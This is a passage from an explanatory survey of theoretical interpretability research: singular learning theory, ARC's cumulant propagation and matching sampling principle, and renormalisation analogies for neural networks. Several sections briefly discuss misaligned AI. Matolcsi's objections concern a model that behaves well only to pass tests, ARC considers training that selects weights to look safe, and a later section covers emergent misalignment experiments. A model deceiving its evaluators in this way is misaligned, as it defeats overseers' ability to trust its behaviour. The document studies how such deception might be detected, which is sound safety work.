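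Vaintrob gives a larger example in *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*. A network with one input, 128 hidden tanh units and 256 weights learns to output zero everywhere. He writes its output as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard series of curves with more and more wiggles. The components with more wiggles are extremely small, and a component affects learning only if its squared size is larger than about 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Suppose the kth component has squared size exp(−3√k). Then about 21 components would affect learning with a million examples, and about 85 with a trillion. The number of relevant components grows as the square of log n, and λ̂ should grow with it instead of staying constant. His sampling experiment agreed with this, though he warns that such sampling is notoriously delicate.

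He originally gave the limiting λ in this example as 64 and concluded that reaching it would take an astronomical amount of data. Readers, including Watanabe, told him that the true value is much lower. *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning* (Watanabe, 2026) reproduces a formula that gives 5.65 for the same network with inputs spread evenly over an interval.

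This correction weakens the example considerably. Each component adds at most about ½ to λ̂, and tanh produces only odd-numbered components, so reaching 64 requires components up to number 255. Under the illustrative rule, that takes about 6 × 10²⁰ examples. Reaching 5.65 requires components only up to number 23, or about two million examples by the same rule, though the real number could be much higher. Vaintrob concedes the error but maintains that the fundamental problem remains. In the same discussion, a reader pointed out that λ doesn't depend on width in a two-layer linear network, and Vaintrob agreed that λ is much lower in such networks.

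His other examples do not depend on this value. For networks that learn modular addition, he cites a mean-field theory, confirmed by experiment, in which each neuron's weights behave like an independent draw from one distribution. The free energy then comes mainly from the large number of neurons, and its leading coefficient is irrational, whereas singular learning theory requires λ to be rational. He does accept the geometric explanation for some linear and shallow quadratic networks, and for models with around 20 weights.

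Murfet told Filan that this is an empirical question, which the theory alone cannot settle because nobody knows all the smaller terms in the formula. Small test systems showed the jumps between solutions that the formula predicts, and the stages in the three-million-weight models are at least consistent with it. He said it was unclear whether very large models behave the same way.

Watanabe argues that singular geometry remains important in wide networks. He compares a network that trains only its output weights with one that also trains its hidden weights, on data where the correct answer is always zero plus noise. In Bayesian learning from n examples, the expected excess loss on new examples is about λ/n. With 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden units, this is about 500,000/n if the hidden weights are fixed, but at most about 13,737/n if they are trained, even though training them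 doubles the number of weights to fit. These come to about 0.05 and 0.0014 for 10 million examples. The proof assumes far more examples than hidden units but doesn't establish how many are enough, which is the point Vaintrob disputes.

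## Estimating a network's average output without running it

Neither the spectrum of a weight matrix nor the learning coefficient determines what a network outputs. The average output over random inputs is more accessible, and for a very small network it follows from the weights in a couple of steps. Take f(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) with independent standard normal inputs. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ is normal with mean 0 and variance 3² + 4² = 25. For a normal z with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of ReLU(z) is σ/√(2π), so

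average output = 5/√(2π) ≈ 1.995

The usual method, Monte Carlo sampling, runs the network on random inputs and averages its outputs. The outputs have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so 100 samples give a standard error of 0.29. Reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 8.5 million forward passes.

The short calculation works because the sum that enters the ReLU is exactly normal. The ReLU's output is not normal, so the sums in the next layer aren't either. Wu and colleagues extend the calculation to deeper networks with an algorithm called cumulant propagation. It passes an approximate description of the distribution from layer to layer without running the network on any input.

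### Passing a distribution through the layers

Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. The first is the mean and the second is the variance, or the covariance for two variables. The third measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are. For a normal distribution, all cumulants from the third onwards are zero, so for other distributions they act as a series of corrections to a normal approximation.

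The algorithm starts from the inputs, which have variance 1 and all other cumulants zero. It then processes each layer in two steps. The first step, multiplying by the weights, changes the cumulants in a simple, exact way. For example, if h₁ and h₂ are independent, the kth cumulant of ah₁ + bh₂ is aᵏ times that of h₁ plus bᵏ times that of h₂. If they are dependent, the formula also includes cross terms.

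The nonlinear step needs an approximation. Wu and colleagues replace the activation function (here, ReLU) with the first few terms of its Hermite expansion. For a standard normal z this begins

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3)

Every term after the first averages to zero, so the mean is the first term, 0.399, or 1/√(2π). Cutting the series off at a given degree leaves the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error. The cumulants of a polynomial depend only on the cumulants of its inputs, so the algorithm can calculate the next layer's cumulants from the current layer's. It keeps only cumulants up to some order K, and at the last layer it returns the estimated mean.

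A two-layer example shows the effect of keeping more cumulants. Let h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − 3x₂), and let the output be ReLU(h₁ − h₂). The two first-layer sums are independent, so h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and variance 17.04. Treating this difference as normal gives an average output of 1.647. Including the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 1.564, still above the exact average of 1.410.

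With only two units, the corrections are large and the series converges slowly. The method suits wide networks because a sum of many similar terms is much closer to normal. If 256 such units fed the last ReLU with equal weights, half positive and half negative, the normal approximation would be wrong by only about 0.04%.

### Why each unit's own variance needs separate treatment

The basic method fails when the same unit appears twice in a cumulant. If two standard normal variables have covariance c, then after the ReLU their covariance is

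0.25c + 0.080c² + 0.007c⁴ + …

For two different units in a network of width n, c is typically about 1/√n, which is 1/16 at width 256. Keeping only the first term then gives an error of about 2%, which shrinks as the network gets wider. But for a unit's covariance with itself, which is its variance, c = 1, so the first term gives 0.25 instead of the correct 0.341, which is 27% too low at any width.

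Wu and colleagues solve this by also expanding powers of the activation function. For example, the average of ReLU(z)² is exactly ½, so the variance is ½ − 1/(2π) = 0.341. When K is odd, they also keep one number from the next order up, which for K = 1 is the sum of all the variances. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the network got wider.

### The guarantee for random networks

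Sampling needs about 1/ε² forward passes to reach a mean squared error of order ε². Each takes about n² operations at a fixed depth, so the total is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that the fastest version of their algorithm reaches the same error in time of order n/ε², a saving that grows in proportion to the width. The theorem requires the following:

- The weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard normal.
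- The number of layers stays fixed as the width grows.
- The activation functions are polynomials.
- ε² is at most of order 1/n², and ε doesn't shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

For larger values of ε², they prove only that a basic version matches sampling up to a constant factor.

The algorithm saves computation partly by storing the cumulants in factorised form. This represents the n³ third-order cumulants, about 17 million at width 256, with only about n² numbers. With K = 3, the squared error falls as 1/n³. Sampling would need about n³ forward passes, or n⁵ operations, to match this, while the basic algorithm needs n⁴ operations and the factorised one n³. The theorem guarantees a smaller saving because K must be a whole number, so a tolerance slightly below 1/n³ already requires K = 4.

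The algorithm estimates the fixed-weight (quenched) average of one particular network, but the guarantee only bounds the error averaged over random weights. It doesn't exclude large errors on a few networks, and it doesn't apply to a network that someone trained or built to mislead the estimator. It also leaves out constant factors, so it doesn't show how wide a network must be for the algorithm to be the better method. The proof doesn't cover ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, although Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it.

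### Tests against sampling

Wu and colleagues therefore tested the algorithm on random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They estimated the true averages from about 17 billion samples per network. At width 256, the factorised versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, but with eight they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on ordinary sampling by at most a factor of about ten.

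Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error divided by the variance of one output is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is their width. Going from two hidden layers to eight multiplies this bound by 4ᴷ, which is 256 when K is 4. Widening the network could offset this increase.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. Measured in seconds, the algorithm is often slower than sampling, as the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges, because its developers have not seriously optimised it for real hardware. (MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are fully connected networks like those in these examples.)

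The advantage is greatest for rare events. In one test, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the average output is a probability. Their algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 samples. If the true probability is about two in a million, that many samples contain no 1s 99% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. A single 1 gives an estimate about 100 times too high. The algorithm's typical error at such probabilities was under 30%, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below what sampling could detect.

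The output of the small network with weights 3 and 4 follows a bell curve, so the probability that it exceeds 25 is as easy to calculate as its mean. That probability is one in 3.5 million. Estimating the probability of a rare output from a language model is much harder, because nobody has a comparable description of the distributions inside it.

The estimates are also differentiable, so gradient descent can use them in place of a sampled loss. Wu and colleagues used them to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary SGD. They suggest that the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random. If the method worked on trained networks, developers could use it to reduce the probability of a dangerous event that never occurs in the training data.

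### The matching sampling principle

ARC hopes to do this for any network. Its matching sampling principle is the conjecture that analysing the weights can always estimate an average output at least as well as sampling can, given a suitable explanation of the network. In its main version, the network takes two random inputs, a context c and a remainder x, and the aim is to estimate the average output over x for a given c. For every architecture there should be an estimator, and for every set of weights an explanation about as long as the list of weights or shorter, such that for every tolerance ε:

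1. The estimator takes no more time than about 1/ε² forward passes.
2. Its squared error, averaged over contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of a single output.
3. The estimator is mechanistic.

The context is needed because, without it, there would be only one average to estimate, and the explanation could just include the answer. A fixed-length explanation can't list the answers for a huge number of contexts, so it has to contain something more general about the network.

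Sampling already meets the first two conditions without any explanation, so the principle adds only the third, that the estimator be "mechanistic". This term has no formal definition. ARC uses it roughly to mean that the estimator deduces its answer from the network's structure instead of inferring it from examples. In 2025, ARC suggested as a rule of thumb that a mechanistic algorithm avoids random sampling.

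The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a different test, under which a mechanistic estimator must never rely on the assumption that unchecked behaviour resembles checked behaviour. The rule applies to the whole network, its parts, and anything the estimator constructs from them. The estimator may choose at random what to check. As in ARC's earlier example, if a network returns 1 on a hundred checked inputs, the estimator can't assume that it returns 1 on the others.

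The estimate could therefore be badly wrong if the unchecked outputs do follow the same pattern. ARC holds that the pattern would then have a reason, which someone could supply as an explanation. The essay says that readers will still not have a complete idea of what "mechanistic" means.

### Why ARC expects an explanation to exist

ARC previously called such arguments heuristic explanations. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation relies on assumptions, such as independence, that can be revised when someone points out a reason to do so. In one of ARC's examples, a circuit returns 1 only if "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true, where each x is a fair coin flip. Each half is true a quarter of the time, so assuming independence gives a 1/16 probability that the circuit returns 1. The correct probability is 1/8, because both halves use x₂. Pointing out this shared input corrects the estimate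 without running the circuit.

Intuitively, a difference too large to be chance must have a cause. If a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, but an estimate based on a simple argument is 50%, a sampler can detect the difference with about 10,000 samples. The cause might be that several parts of the circuit share inputs, which an explanation can mention. Or the output might depend on only a few input bits, in which case the estimator has time to check the possible values of those bits directly.

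Mathematicians already reason like this about prime numbers. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If the primality of p and p + 2 were independent, about one number in 190 would start a pair of primes that differ by two, and there would be infinitely many such pairs. Nobody has proved that there are, but mathematicians would be astonished if there weren't. ARC's no-coincidence principle generalises this to the claim that every surprising mathematical statement has a reasonably short explanation.

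An estimator based on a good explanation can far outperform sampling. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating each probability separately takes a few million samples, and multiplying the results gives the catastrophe's probability, 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

The principle remains a conjecture because ARC has methods only for restricted cases. Besides random networks, these include estimating how often a random logic formula is true and the volume of the overlap between randomly chosen half-spaces. The full principle would also cover a "network" that is a universal computer stopped after a million steps. A single estimator would then have to handle every program run for that long, given an explanation of each. That estimator would also work for every neural network.

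### Building the explanation during training

An explanation is useful in practice only if it can be found, so ARC has a second version of the principle, which it calls "train and explain". For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that receives the same random choices, takes a comparable amount of time, and builds the explanation as training proceeds. The estimator then has to match sampling on average over training runs. If explaining took as much computation as training, the total would double, which ARC considers a small burden for avoiding a catastrophe.

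One reason to watch training is that a network's finished weights may not reveal how it works. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs, is possible. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from. Analysing the weights of a network scrambled this way might reveal little about how it originally worked. The explaining algorithm could still record each piece of structure as training adds it.

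It could also record that a network's average output is extreme by chance, which might happen if a training procedure tried many networks and kept an extreme one. No structural fact about the weights would explain the extreme average, but an algorithm that had tracked the selection could record it. The estimator would have to rely on this record because it couldn't verify it.

### What training adds

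Cumulant propagation works on random weights because the low-order cumulants capture the most important departures from a normal distribution, but training can make high-order cumulants important too. Suppose x₁ to x₄ are independent coin flips, each +1 or −1, and a trained unit computes their product, as in sparse parity. Any four of these five numbers are independent, so all their cumulants up to the fourth order are the same as for five independent coin flips. An estimator that keeps cumulants only up to the fourth order (K = 4) and treats the five numbers as independent puts the probability that all five are +1 at 1/32. The true probability is 1/16, because the product is +1 whenever all four inputs are.

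Keeping every high-order cumulant would take too much computation, so the estimator needs a way to select the ones that matter. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests giving the estimator advice that identifies them, with another algorithm updating the advice after every training step. The advice might instead describe a more structured ensemble, from which the trained weights look like a typical random draw. ARC doubts that its original version of this second idea works as stated.

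The simplest trained case ARC has attempted is a network with one very wide hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights are random and SGD trains only the second. Low-order cumulants are not enough even here. ARC's approach describes the whole network, up to its last activation function, as a polynomial in the inputs and uses the polynomial's coefficients as the explanation. If the hidden layer is wide enough for the chosen tolerance, the coefficients fit within the permitted length, and ARC believes that an algorithm could learn them alongside SGD. Calculating the average output then requires an infinite sum. When ARC described this work in 2025, it could approximate the sum by brute force for an extremely wide layer but had no efficient method for a moderately wide one. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem in which the estimator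 has to use structure.

Real inputs are another difficulty because nobody has a formula for the distribution of prompts that people send to a chatbot, only examples of them. ARC proposes learning the distribution from examples and then calculating the network's average over it. Suppose an input x is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean that happens to be 0, and we want the probability that x exceeds 3. With T examples, counting those above 3 gives a squared error of about 0.00135/T. Estimating the mean first and then calculating the probability gives about 0.00002/T, nearly 70 times smaller. But this relies on x being normally distributed, and text has no such simple distribution.

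This approach uses sampling. ARC permits sampling from the outside world but not from the network, because training may have selected weights that make the network look safe, whereas natural data has not been selected to deceive anyone. Deliberately poisoned training data would be an exception.

Recurrent networks are even harder. They use the same weights at every step of a sequence, which creates correlations between steps, and with enough time and memory they can carry out any computation. ARC has no method even for random recurrent networks and thinks finding one could be a major step towards the full principle.

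Depth remains a problem for ordinary random networks too. In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened a public contest to improve on its methods, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The first full phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. The second, which closes on 17 October 2026, uses networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep and allows enough computation for roughly 65,000 forward passes per network, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. This lowers the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjectured error formula is right, the lower ratio should favour cumulant propagation, which lost its advantage at a ratio of 1/32 in the earlier tests.

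### Trained networks with as few as ten weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks, each with between 8 and 1,408 weights. In the family ARC has studied longest, a recurrent network reads a list of numbers and must identify the position of the second largest. ARC wants to use such a network's weights to estimate its accuracy on random lists.

The smallest network in this family has ten weights and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. ARC built an ideal version by hand. Its two hidden units start at zero and receive the first number, x₀, which turns them into ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀). After the second number they become

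ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁)

The score for the first position is the first unit minus the second, and the score for the second position is the second unit minus the first. For the list 3, 1, the units end at 0 and 2. The scores are therefore −2 and 2, and the network correctly chooses the second position.

The trained network does almost the same thing. In part of the input space it multiplies x₀ and x₁ by coefficients that differ by about one part in 2,000, so it makes mistakes when the two numbers are nearly equal. ARC used this to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating the rate by sampling would have required tens of thousands of lists.

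ARC also uses a method called surprise accounting to measure how much of a network an explanation leaves to coincidence. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights contributed 14 bits, comparing coefficients in four regions contributed 4, and finding two near-equalities to one part in 2,048 contributed 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much as training needed to select the network, so ARC considers the network fully understood by this measure.

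ARC used approximate symmetries to roughly match the efficiency of sampling for a network with 32 weights that processes lists of three numbers, and thinks it more or less has a full explanation of that network. It does not have one for a network with 432 weights that processes lists of ten numbers. This larger network has 16 hidden units and an accuracy of 95.3%. One unit approximately stores the largest number seen before the latest one, and another records how much the latest number raises that maximum. Others compute the maximum with one number left out. ARC used these ideas to build a network by hand with 22 hidden units and 99% accuracy. But most of the trained network's units have too many connections to describe so simply, and the approximation errors add up. ARC has therefore been unable to turn its partial understanding into a good estimate of the accuracy, and says that matching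 sampling here would be a major breakthrough.

The problem seems to have still been open in mid-2026, when Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, described explaining the AlgZoo networks as a milestone that ARC had yet to reach. A commenter claimed to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-weight network exactly and got 0.953019, which matches a sampled figure to all six decimal places. The code is private, so others cannot check the claim. The match is also odd, because a sampled accuracy is normally reliable to six decimal places only after tens of billions of samples.

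### Matolcsi's objections

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Matolcsi (2025) explains why he became sceptical of the agenda after more than a year as a researcher at ARC. He doubts the no-coincidence principle but doesn't rule it out. Mathematicians have long used heuristic arguments without creating a formal language for them, and he thinks creating one would be a revolution in mathematics.

Matolcsi's greatest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the training data did, and the reason for that is in American history, not in the weights. An explanation has to take some such facts as given. But an explanation that also took "the model behaves well when asked to" as a fact about the data would miss a model that behaves well only to pass tests. Matolcsi saw no clear way to separate the two kinds of fact.

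The search for explanations might also use up its computation on explanations that the model doesn't use, before reaching anything relevant to deception. For example, a model could have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might then try to rediscover Newton's theory. A related difficulty arises when a model uses a web browser or talks to people, because its success then depends on things that its weights don't contain.

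One ARC researcher replied that Matolcsi was basically right about the first worry. Any model that raises realistic safety problems will have learned from real data, so ARC can't avoid the question of unexplained facts. The researcher still preferred to develop explanations for purely mathematical settings first.

A longer reply in 2026, from someone who had recently returned to ARC, takes the bolder position that ARC now expects to explain everything about a purely computational system. For example, ARC should be able to calculate how much losing a queen reduces a chess program's chance of winning, more accurately than by playing out games with the same amount of computation. It would need unexplained facts only for data from the outside world, and would prefer the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. That favours a simple fact such as "Obama follows Barack" over "this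 model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model itself.

The reply also drops the idea of dividing effort between questions. ARC now wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that covers all the structure training has added. The estimator would handle details without structure, and it becomes more accurate with more computing time.

This answers part of the objection about wasted effort, since the search no longer requires deciding which behaviours deserve an explanation. But it requires a complete account of the learned structure, which ARC can't yet provide for a network of 432 weights in a purely computational setting. The proposal for real data has been tested even less. Even according to the reply, choosing which facts about the outside world to model still involves deciding where to direct effort.

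Christiano says ARC's plan relies on two assumptions. The first is that all computational behaviour has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding this explanation is not much harder than training the network, which he gives less than a 50% chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

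## Whether the fine detail of the weights can be ignored

ARC wants an explanation about as large as the network. Other researchers hope that most of the detail in the weights has little effect on the behaviour people care about, and that they can therefore predict it from far fewer numbers.

### Gases, bridges and the sunrise

A common argument for pessimism is that nobody can inspect GPT-3's 175 billion weights and make them safe. Defenders of the gas analogy reply that this reasoning would also rule out safe engines, since the gas in an engine has far more molecules than GPT-3 has weights. The careful version of the analogy claims that a large number of parts is no obstacle in itself, and that the most useful objects of study are probably much larger than single weights. It doesn't claim that networks are easy to predict or that advanced AI will be safe.

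Critics point out that bulk matter can also behave unexpectedly. Chemists have sometimes lost the ability to make a crystal form they had produced for years, because a more stable form appeared and traces of it seeded every later batch. Chemists also keep conditions constant to get a uniform product, whereas people want an AI system to cope with new situations. And a reliable law may be irrelevant to the behaviour people worry about. For example, knowing that no AI system can send a signal faster than light doesn't help predict whether one will deceive its users.

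Vaintrob uses a similar comparison in *Statistical localization in disordered systems, and dreaming of more realistic interpretability endpoints*. He says that both enthusiasts and sceptics of interpretability tell him that only a mathematical proof of safe behaviour would give robust assurance. He replies that, by that standard, nobody could expect the sun to rise tomorrow without modelling its subatomic particles and proving that they won't spontaneously explode, and a bridge expert would have to model every particle in the bridge.

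This is a good reply to anyone who demands a proof about every part. But engineers trust a bridge because long experience with steel has taught them which details, such as cracks and rust, affect its strength. Nobody has comparable knowledge about networks, though physicists have a general method, called renormalisation, for working out which details matter.

### Summing out every second spin

The standard first example is a chain of spins, each +1 or −1, in which only neighbours interact. The Gibbs distribution gives an arrangement of the chain a probability proportional to

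exp(K × sum of the products of neighbouring spins)

where the coupling K is the strength of the interaction divided by the temperature. *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026), a graduate course in quantum mechanics, shows how to replace this chain with a shorter one by summing over every second spin.

Take a spin s₂ between s₁ and s₃. Adding the terms for s₂ = 1 and s₂ = −1 gives 2 cosh(K(s₁ + s₃)), which is 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree and 2 if they differ. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ would favour agreement by a factor of exp(2K′). The short chain therefore matches the long one if

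exp(2K′) = cosh 2K

*Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024) gives the same rule in a more convenient form:

tanh K′ = (tanh K)²

Since tanh K is less than 1, squaring it again and again brings it towards zero. The table starts from K = 1.

| Steps | Original spacings between remaining spins | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 |
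| 3 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.00016 |

Neighbours in the original chain agree 88% of the time, but spins 32 places apart agree only 50.008%. The procedure introduces no error, because the correlations between the remaining spins stay exactly as they were (*Introduction to renormalization* derives this), but it discards all information about the spins in between.

Fine detail can disappear completely. Suppose the couplings along a chain of spins alternate, with tanh K equal to 0.9 for one and 0.4 for the next. Summing out every second spin multiplies the values on either side of it, which gives 0.36. A uniform chain with tanh K = 0.6 also gives 0.36. After this step the two chains are identical, so no measurement of the remaining spins could distinguish them.

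Physicists call a quantity irrelevant if it shrinks under repeated coarse-graining, relevant if it grows, and marginal if it stays about the same. The coupling K in this chain shrinks. A weak magnetic field grows, because each step multiplies it by 1 + tanh 2K. If the coupling starts at K = 1, a field of 0.001 almost doubles at the first step and levels off at about 0.0074 once the coupling has practically vanished. Irrelevance is always relative to a scale, so the coupling can determine how often neighbouring spins agree even though it hardly affects spins 32 places apart.

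The fine detail of a network's weights can be ignored only if the network has a property like separation of scales, which means that a system's small-scale details can vary within some range without materially changing the large-scale behaviour of interest.

### A programme for neural networks

Lauren Greenspan and colleagues proposed looking for it in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, which appeared in February 2026. A researcher would start with three things:

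- a set of features, such as directions in a network's activations or components of a kernel
- a scale found in the network, with a cutoff between coarse and fine features
- one or more behaviours to predict, with an error budget for each

The method would return a smaller set of effective features, rank them by their influence on the chosen behaviour, and bound the influence of everything it left out. It would guarantee that, given the coarse description, "perturbations confined to the irrelevant subspace cannot change observable X more than" ε. For example, if the effective features put the probability of a dangerous answer at 0.002 and ε is 0.001, the true probability can't exceed 0.003. Greenspan and colleagues want the guarantee to hold even for rare, potentially catastrophic perturbations.

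Renormalisation already makes predictions in one case. Jessica Howard and colleagues applied it to Gaussian-process regression, the kind of learning that very wide networks perform when their features stay fixed. The kernel splits the target function into components, each with an eigenvalue λ. With noise variance σ² and n training examples, regression learns roughly a fraction λ/(λ + σ²/n) of a component. If σ² is 1 and n is 1,000, the fraction is 99% for λ = 0.1 and 1% for λ = 0.00001. Howard and colleagues summed out the components that regression could not learn from the data, and found that this has the same effect as changing the noise level. The resulting theory predicts how the average error falls with more data on many real datasets, but it doesn't bound rare errors.

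Researchers don't agree on what the scale should be for a language model. In the chain, distance determines which spins are neighbours and what counts as coarse. Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates for networks, including the eigenvalues of a kernel and the length of a stretch of text. They expect the right scale to be a combination that researchers still have to discover. The scale is clearest in a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many steps. The noise level is a natural scale there because the overall composition emerges before the textures.

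Networks also lack an agreed notion of locality. Two inputs might be "near" each other because they contain neighbouring words or because the network treats them as similar. A poor choice of locality could make the coarse description harder to understand than the original, as happens even in physics. The chain is unusually easy because, as *Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) explains, summing out spins creates no new kinds of coupling. On a two-dimensional grid, the same step creates interactions between distant spins, and dropping these to keep the description simple makes the answers inexact.

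Greenspan and colleagues also concede that the bound they consider reachable is probabilistic, though they would prefer a strict limit on the effect of every discarded component. The two kinds of bound can differ greatly. Suppose a method discards 10,000 components, each of which adds either 0.01 or −0.01 to the output. If the signs are independent and equally likely, the total is typically about 1 in size, and it exceeds 6 at most about three times in 100 million. A strict bound has to allow for all the signs agreeing, which would make the total 100 in size.

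Some features may be "dangerously irrelevant", a term from physics for quantities that shrink under coarse-graining but still have a decisive effect at large scales. The programme's researchers list this as a way their method could fail. They also expect that any strict guarantees will come first for toy models and might weaken in realistic ones.

### An idea from disordered materials

Vaintrob, one of those authors, suggests Anderson localisation as a possible route to stronger results. It occurs in some disordered materials, such as a semiconductor with scattered impurity atoms. As Vaintrob understands it, someone studying the surroundings of one spin can provably ignore distant spins, or replace them with a smooth background that affects the local behaviour in a controlled way.

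He proposes treating the training examples as the particles of a disordered material. A theorem would then assume something about the data, for example that the examples are hierarchically related and otherwise random, but nothing about the network's internal workings, where misalignment could go undetected. He hopes for a proof that a model's way of completing one sentence is equivalent to its behaviour on similar sentences, apart from small changes of provably low complexity. Researchers could then rule out deception in the lowest-level interactions, which would be too simple for the reasoning that deception requires, and look for it at higher levels.

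Vaintrob calls the essay "half fever dream". He says this area of physics isn't his field, he hasn't read the relevant papers, and he doesn't believe in the model he describes. He does claim that theories of this kind exist and can reduce very complex behaviour to local interactions. Nobody has stated such a theorem for a language model. Transformers make it harder to find one, because attention can connect a token directly to tokens far back in the text. In the spin chain, an influence has to pass through every spin in between and gets weaker each time.

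### Training can coordinate small changes

The gas analogy has a weakness whatever scale is chosen. All the molecules in a box could gather in the left half, and no process selects for that arrangement. But training selects weights for their combined effect on the output. If the 10,000 discarded components could lower the loss by all having the same sign, gradient descent would push them towards the same sign.

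The theory of wide networks contains an example. In the network with 10,000 hidden units, training moved each output weight by only about 0.025. This changed the variance of the weights by about 0.06%, while the variance of 10,000 weights differs by about 1.4% from one random draw to another, so comparing only the variances would not reveal that the network had learned anything.

Experiments on language models show that a developer can change behaviour by specifying very little. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, adjusted 13 numbers (26 bytes) in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83%.

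Each of the 13 numbers sets the strength of a fixed random pattern of changes, rather than the value of a single weight, and the method applies these patterns across many weight matrices. The model may also have already had most of the skill. Morris and colleagues mention evidence that Qwen models saw similar problems in pretraining. In a second set-up, with harder training problems, they report that adjusting 13 numbers raised accuracy on GSM8K from 88.2% to 91.8%. However, it also raised accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 3.3% to 16.0%.

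The breadth of a behavioural change doesn't have to match the size of the weight change either. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports experiments with LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and adds a correction of limited rank. The rank is the maximum number of independent directions the correction can use. In a model with 32 billion weights, broad misalignment was most common at rank 1 and fell almost to zero as the rank rose to 64. Among coherent prose answers, the misaligned share fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. In a model with 7 billion weights, broad misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

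Single weights can matter too, unlike single molecules in a gas. Researchers have found "super weights", a few weights that are critical to a model's performance. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that they exist in two OLMo models. But setting the largest-magnitude weights to zero did no harm in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Gemma-2-9B-it, even though the largest weights in the Qwen model were bigger than those in the smaller OLMo model. So single weights are not critical in every language model, and those that are cannot always be found by their size.

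### A cutoff that removes the wrong part

A simple way to coarse-grain a weight matrix is to keep the directions in which it amplifies signals most and drop the rest. The amplification in each direction is called a singular value. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, tried this on BERT. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning the model on a question-answering task made no clear difference to its final accuracy. When they fine-tuned first and then removed the smallest tenth, accuracy fell sharply. From these accuracy results, they warn that compressing an aligned model this way could erase its alignment, but they did not test this.

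In Pythia, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values from some matrices did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle. The size of a singular value is therefore an unreliable measure of its relevance.

The effects of reinforcement learning may be especially hard to detect from the largest directions. According to *The Path Not Taken* (2025), reinforcement learning changes language models mainly outside those directions and largely preserves the singular values, whereas supervised fine-tuning targets those directions and distorts the singular values. *GCPO* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning occasionally changes the largest directions more than usual, often shortly before accuracy on held-out questions falls. Amplifying these changes lowered accuracy. Someone who monitored only the largest directions might therefore see the harmful changes but miss much of what the model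 had usefully learned.

These results are hard to reconcile, because the fine-tuning in the BERT experiment was supervised, yet the model came to depend on small singular values. The studies used different models and measured different things. A fine-tuned model might depend on directions that have small singular values and that training barely changed.

### Too structured for averages, too large to list

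An objection from ecology applies even if nobody hides anything in the weights. Astronomers can calculate the planets' orbits one by one because there are few planets, and physicists can average over the molecules of a gas because the molecules are numerous, alike and well mixed. Some ecologists argue that most ecosystems lie in between, as small-to-middle-number systems in which local interactions matter too much for averages to work. Ecologists may be able to predict the mix of species in a forest but not which tree will fill a particular gap.

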